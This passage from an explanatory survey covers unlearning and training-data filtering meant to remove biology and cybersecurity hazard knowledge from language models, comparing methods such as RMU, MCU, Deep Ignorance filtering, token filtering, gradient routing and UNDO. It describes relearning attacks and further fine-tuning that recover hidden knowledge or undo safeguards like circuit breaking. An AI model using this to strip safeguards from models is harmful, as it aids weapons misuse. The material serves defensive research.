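| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 60.6 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| Feed-forward loss | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
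| Feed-forward loss with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR and SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

CIR with the feed-forward loss did much better than the standard methods. With chance subtracted, retraining restored 37% of the original cybersecurity knowledge and 12% of the biology knowledge, and the model's general ability hardly changed. Adding MCU reduced these figures to 20% and 4%. CIR was much less effective with RMU, so its effectiveness also depends on the loss. The paper calls SAM's benefits inconsistent, but combined with CIR, SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on biology.

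MCU also outperformed CIR when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well before retraining, but its results varied between models. After retraining, the cybersecurity score was 24.3% with Gemma 2 9B and 36.4% with Qwen3 8B.

The experiments had no control, and there are signs that one would have changed the figures. Gradient ascent's biology score after retraining was five points above the original model's, so retraining apparently taught the model something about answering the questions. Sondej and Yang found that some cybersecurity questions are easy to guess. The longest option was correct for 52% of the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Some of the 20% that remained with MCU may therefore be due to better guessing. The held-out sets had only about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions, so differences of a few points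 between the best methods mean little.

It is also unclear whether these methods can remove a whole hazardous subject. The full datasets covered only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and Sondej and Yang expect that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write much of the forget set, and publishing it would be dangerous.

### What a failed recovery can establish

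If a relearning test with a suitable control recovers knowledge, that knowledge was still in the weights. Knowledge that the test fails to recover may still be there, because the test tries only a particular procedure with a limited amount of training. For example, Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss hidden facts if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, since retraining on some facts would then not restore the others.

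The result can also depend on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching through many settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

More training could matter too. In the simplified model that Xiao and colleagues use to explain MCU, the share of a change that retraining has reversed after $T$ steps, in a direction where activity has variance $\sigma_k^2$, is roughly

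$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same recovery takes a hundred times as many steps. By this formula, MCU delays recovery without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that the training signal in these directions largely cancels out between examples, so no amount of retraining on related material could reliably restore what the model had there. The experiments can't confirm this, because a low score after a fixed amount of retraining doesn't separate slow recovery from no recovery at all.

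There is also no single strongest test. Xiao and colleagues also tried pulling the unlearned model's internal activity back towards the original model's, which they describe as a stronger attack because it directly targets the changes MCU makes to it. But with MCU, the cybersecurity score was 28.7% after this test, lower than the 31.6% after ordinary retraining. They did not test MCU against rounding or adversarial questions, so their results don't show whether it withstands either.

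A model could pass this test because it has lost the ability to learn. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out that good performance on existing tasks does not show that a model can still learn new ones. The tester should check that the model has learned the facts used for retraining, and that it can learn an unrelated task about as easily as the original model can.

Failure to recover a fact is more convincing evidence of its removal if the same procedure has exposed hidden knowledge known to be present in a model. Deeb and Roger created a model for which this could be checked. They taught it random birthdays in the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

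Even a well-designed test has a margin of error. Deeb and Roger's was up to about 5.5 percentage points, with 157 held-out questions and two runs. An unlearned model that matched its control exactly could still hold a few of the facts, and a few may be enough if they describe a dangerous procedure. A developer can honestly report only a bound, such as that held-out accuracy stayed within six percentage points of the control's after a stated amount of training with the best settings found. That may be adequate for a model that stays on the company's servers, but once the weights are public, other people can train for longer and try methods the developer never considered.

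## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

Even the best unlearning methods give only a bound on how much hidden knowledge remains. A developer who needs more assurance, especially before publishing the weights, can try to stop the model from learning the material during training. This requires deciding what counts as hazardous before an expensive training run, so the approach suits a whole subject, such as pathogen enhancement, better than a single fact about Dana Reyes.

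### Filtering documents

The simplest approach is to remove hazardous documents from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a two-step filter, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

1. **Blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B picked out key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the training data.
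2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained mainly to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it removed 5% of documents instead of 9%. Running both steps on all the data would have increased the amount of computation by less than 1%.

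The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The next column compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. Guessing would score about 25% on both.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answer text | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
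|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering lowered the answer-text score to about chance and hardly affected general ability. The multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some options. The unfiltered model had learned little of this material either, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a far more capable model.

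For a filtered model, a relearning test measures how much training an attacker needs to teach it the hazardous material, since it has little hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

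Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They report that the filtered model's advantage can disappear, though they tested this only in short runs with three random seeds. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, noting that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

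A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but every combination of defences they tested failed when the model was both trained further and given an abstract. They argue that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker if the person needs help to understand the paper or to combine it with others.

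The researchers also tried adding false versions of the hazardous documents to the last stage of training, an idea from synthetic document finetuning. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents helped the models guess by familiarising them with biological terms, without giving them a coherent false belief.

### Filtering tokens

Hazardous passages can appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a model can learn from very small amounts of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

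A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced accuracy in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

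The largest token-filtered model also needed 13 times as many tokens of further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one treated with RMU did. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. This happened even though one might expect a model with no medical knowledge to be bad at recognising medical questions, and so at refusing them.

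These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of what it was meant to keep.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of the removed documents to suppress the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but it did little general damage here, presumably because ordinary training kept repairing the model. The table gives results for a model with about a billion parameters. The middle column shows how many tokens of medical papers the model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The last column shows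 the increase in loss on the correct answers to biology questions, measured before that training; smaller is better.

| Method | Tokens needed to catch up | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

Relearning took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone, and the advantage of suppression grew with model size. But two million tokens is still a small amount of text, and by the end of a longer attack the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one. These figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* used a larger model, a different subject and question-answering tests.

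### Training hazardous knowledge into parts that can be deleted

A filter leaves in any hazardous text that it fails to detect. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method of the same name that is meant to address this problem. The model trains on all the text, but text labelled as hazardous changes only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

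Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a reserved group $\theta_f$ and the rest, $\theta_r$. On text labelled as hazardous, training changes only the reserved weights:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_f} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. On text labelled as harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

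The method can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned about virology from labelled text, they also help predict unlabelled virology text. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about virology. In a test with children's stories, the original method removed stories about forests from the model more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some of those stories lacked labels, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

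Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have trained on all 144 million. The share that leaked into the remaining weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

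They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of further training to regain its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 after RMU. A strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, did equally well on this test, but the model lost more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Selective masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

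In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) described GRAM, a method that puts each sensitive subject in its own removable module. They trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. An AI company could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects.

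With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, the 800-million-parameter model with its modules removed predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Neither figure would fall to zero even with perfect removal, because general knowledge of language also helps predict specialist text. The researchers don't know whether later training, such as training to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

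### Distilling an unlearned model

These methods all require a new training run on labelled data. A developer who already has a trained model could instead unlearn the material and then distil the result, training a second model, the student, to imitate the first. The student reads ordinary text and learns to match the first model's probabilities for the next token, rather than the token that actually follows. If the unlearned model's predictions about pathogens are uninformative, the student can't learn anything useful from them. Knowledge still hidden in the first model's weights isn't passed on, because the student doesn't receive those weights.

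Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this explanation with small models that knew both English and Korean. They trained one of these models until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never seen Korean, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as one that had never seen it. The first model's old weights therefore still helped it relearn Korean, even though its outputs had changed.

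Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning harder but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

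Those figures come from small models made to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. On WMDP, UNDO made Gemma 2 2B slower to relearn hazardous material but lowered its MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

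Distillation can also pass on any knowledge that remains in the unlearned model's outputs. If the unlearned model still gives the text of the correct answer the highest probability, as some of the models that Shone and Dunlap tested did, the student model might learn the answer too. The developer should therefore check these probabilities before distilling.

### What laboratories have disclosed

In 2025, several leading laboratories warned that their models might soon help people make dangerous weapons. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind expected a Gemini model might reach the company's critical level within months.

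The same paper cites documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful content from training data, but reports that none of them specified what the company had removed, how much, how, or how it had checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that by early 2026 most leading laboratories used at least basic filtering for safety. They also cite experiments that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, in which filtering documents reduced knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These sources show that laboratories filter training data, but not how well the filters work on the models people use.

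Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

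### Leaks, deduction and lost expertise

Filters may become less reliable as training sets grow. If 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set is hazardous, a filter that catches 98% of the hazardous tokens still lets through 20 million. A filter that sensitive may also flag many harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier found 98% of hazardous biology documents at one setting, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They also cite work on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters.

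In experiments so far, however, both token filtering and GRAM worked better in larger models. But the largest model tested had only 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains, as in deep unlearning. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a filter broad enough to be safe could make the model useless for biology. They suggest that gradient routing could remove a narrower set of abilities, though the overlap between useful and dangerous science would still be a problem. Rathi and Radford reply that a model that has to derive a procedure must reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more chances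 to detect it. This reply is reasonable for a model on a company's servers, but it doesn't apply to a copy on a stranger's computer, where nobody monitors the model.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model also withholds it from vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer can keep a full version for approved users, either by switching on modules or by training a filtered model further on the missing material. Further training may produce a weaker specialist, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject better when it is part of their original training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving approved users a filtered model with access to a database of sensitive documents, because the model can still use information in its prompt.

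*Position* (2026) argues that a government could use the methods that remove weapons knowledge to keep a model from knowing about a protest. Filtering a public dataset can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Disclosing which subjects a filter covers would make such misuse easier to detect, and a company could do this without publishing the hazardous documents.

### Open weights and access through a service

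Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model matters most when its weights are released openly, because output filters and most unlearning methods then offer little protection and the developer cannot recall the copies. But an attacker can still train the model on hazardous papers or put them in the prompt. A developer who uses removable modules has to delete the sensitive ones before release, since anyone could switch a disabled module back on.

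A company that offers its model only through a service can combine filtering with other safeguards, such as blocking hazardous documents in prompts, limiting what the model finds through search, monitoring its reasoning and checking who is asking for sensitive help. It can also withdraw the model if it later finds a mistake in the filter. If someone gets past the other safeguards, filtering still helps because the model contains less hazardous knowledge. For a service, the case for modules or two versions of the model may be stronger, since the company can verify a vaccine researcher before granting access, whereas an open release gives the researcher and an attacker the same model.
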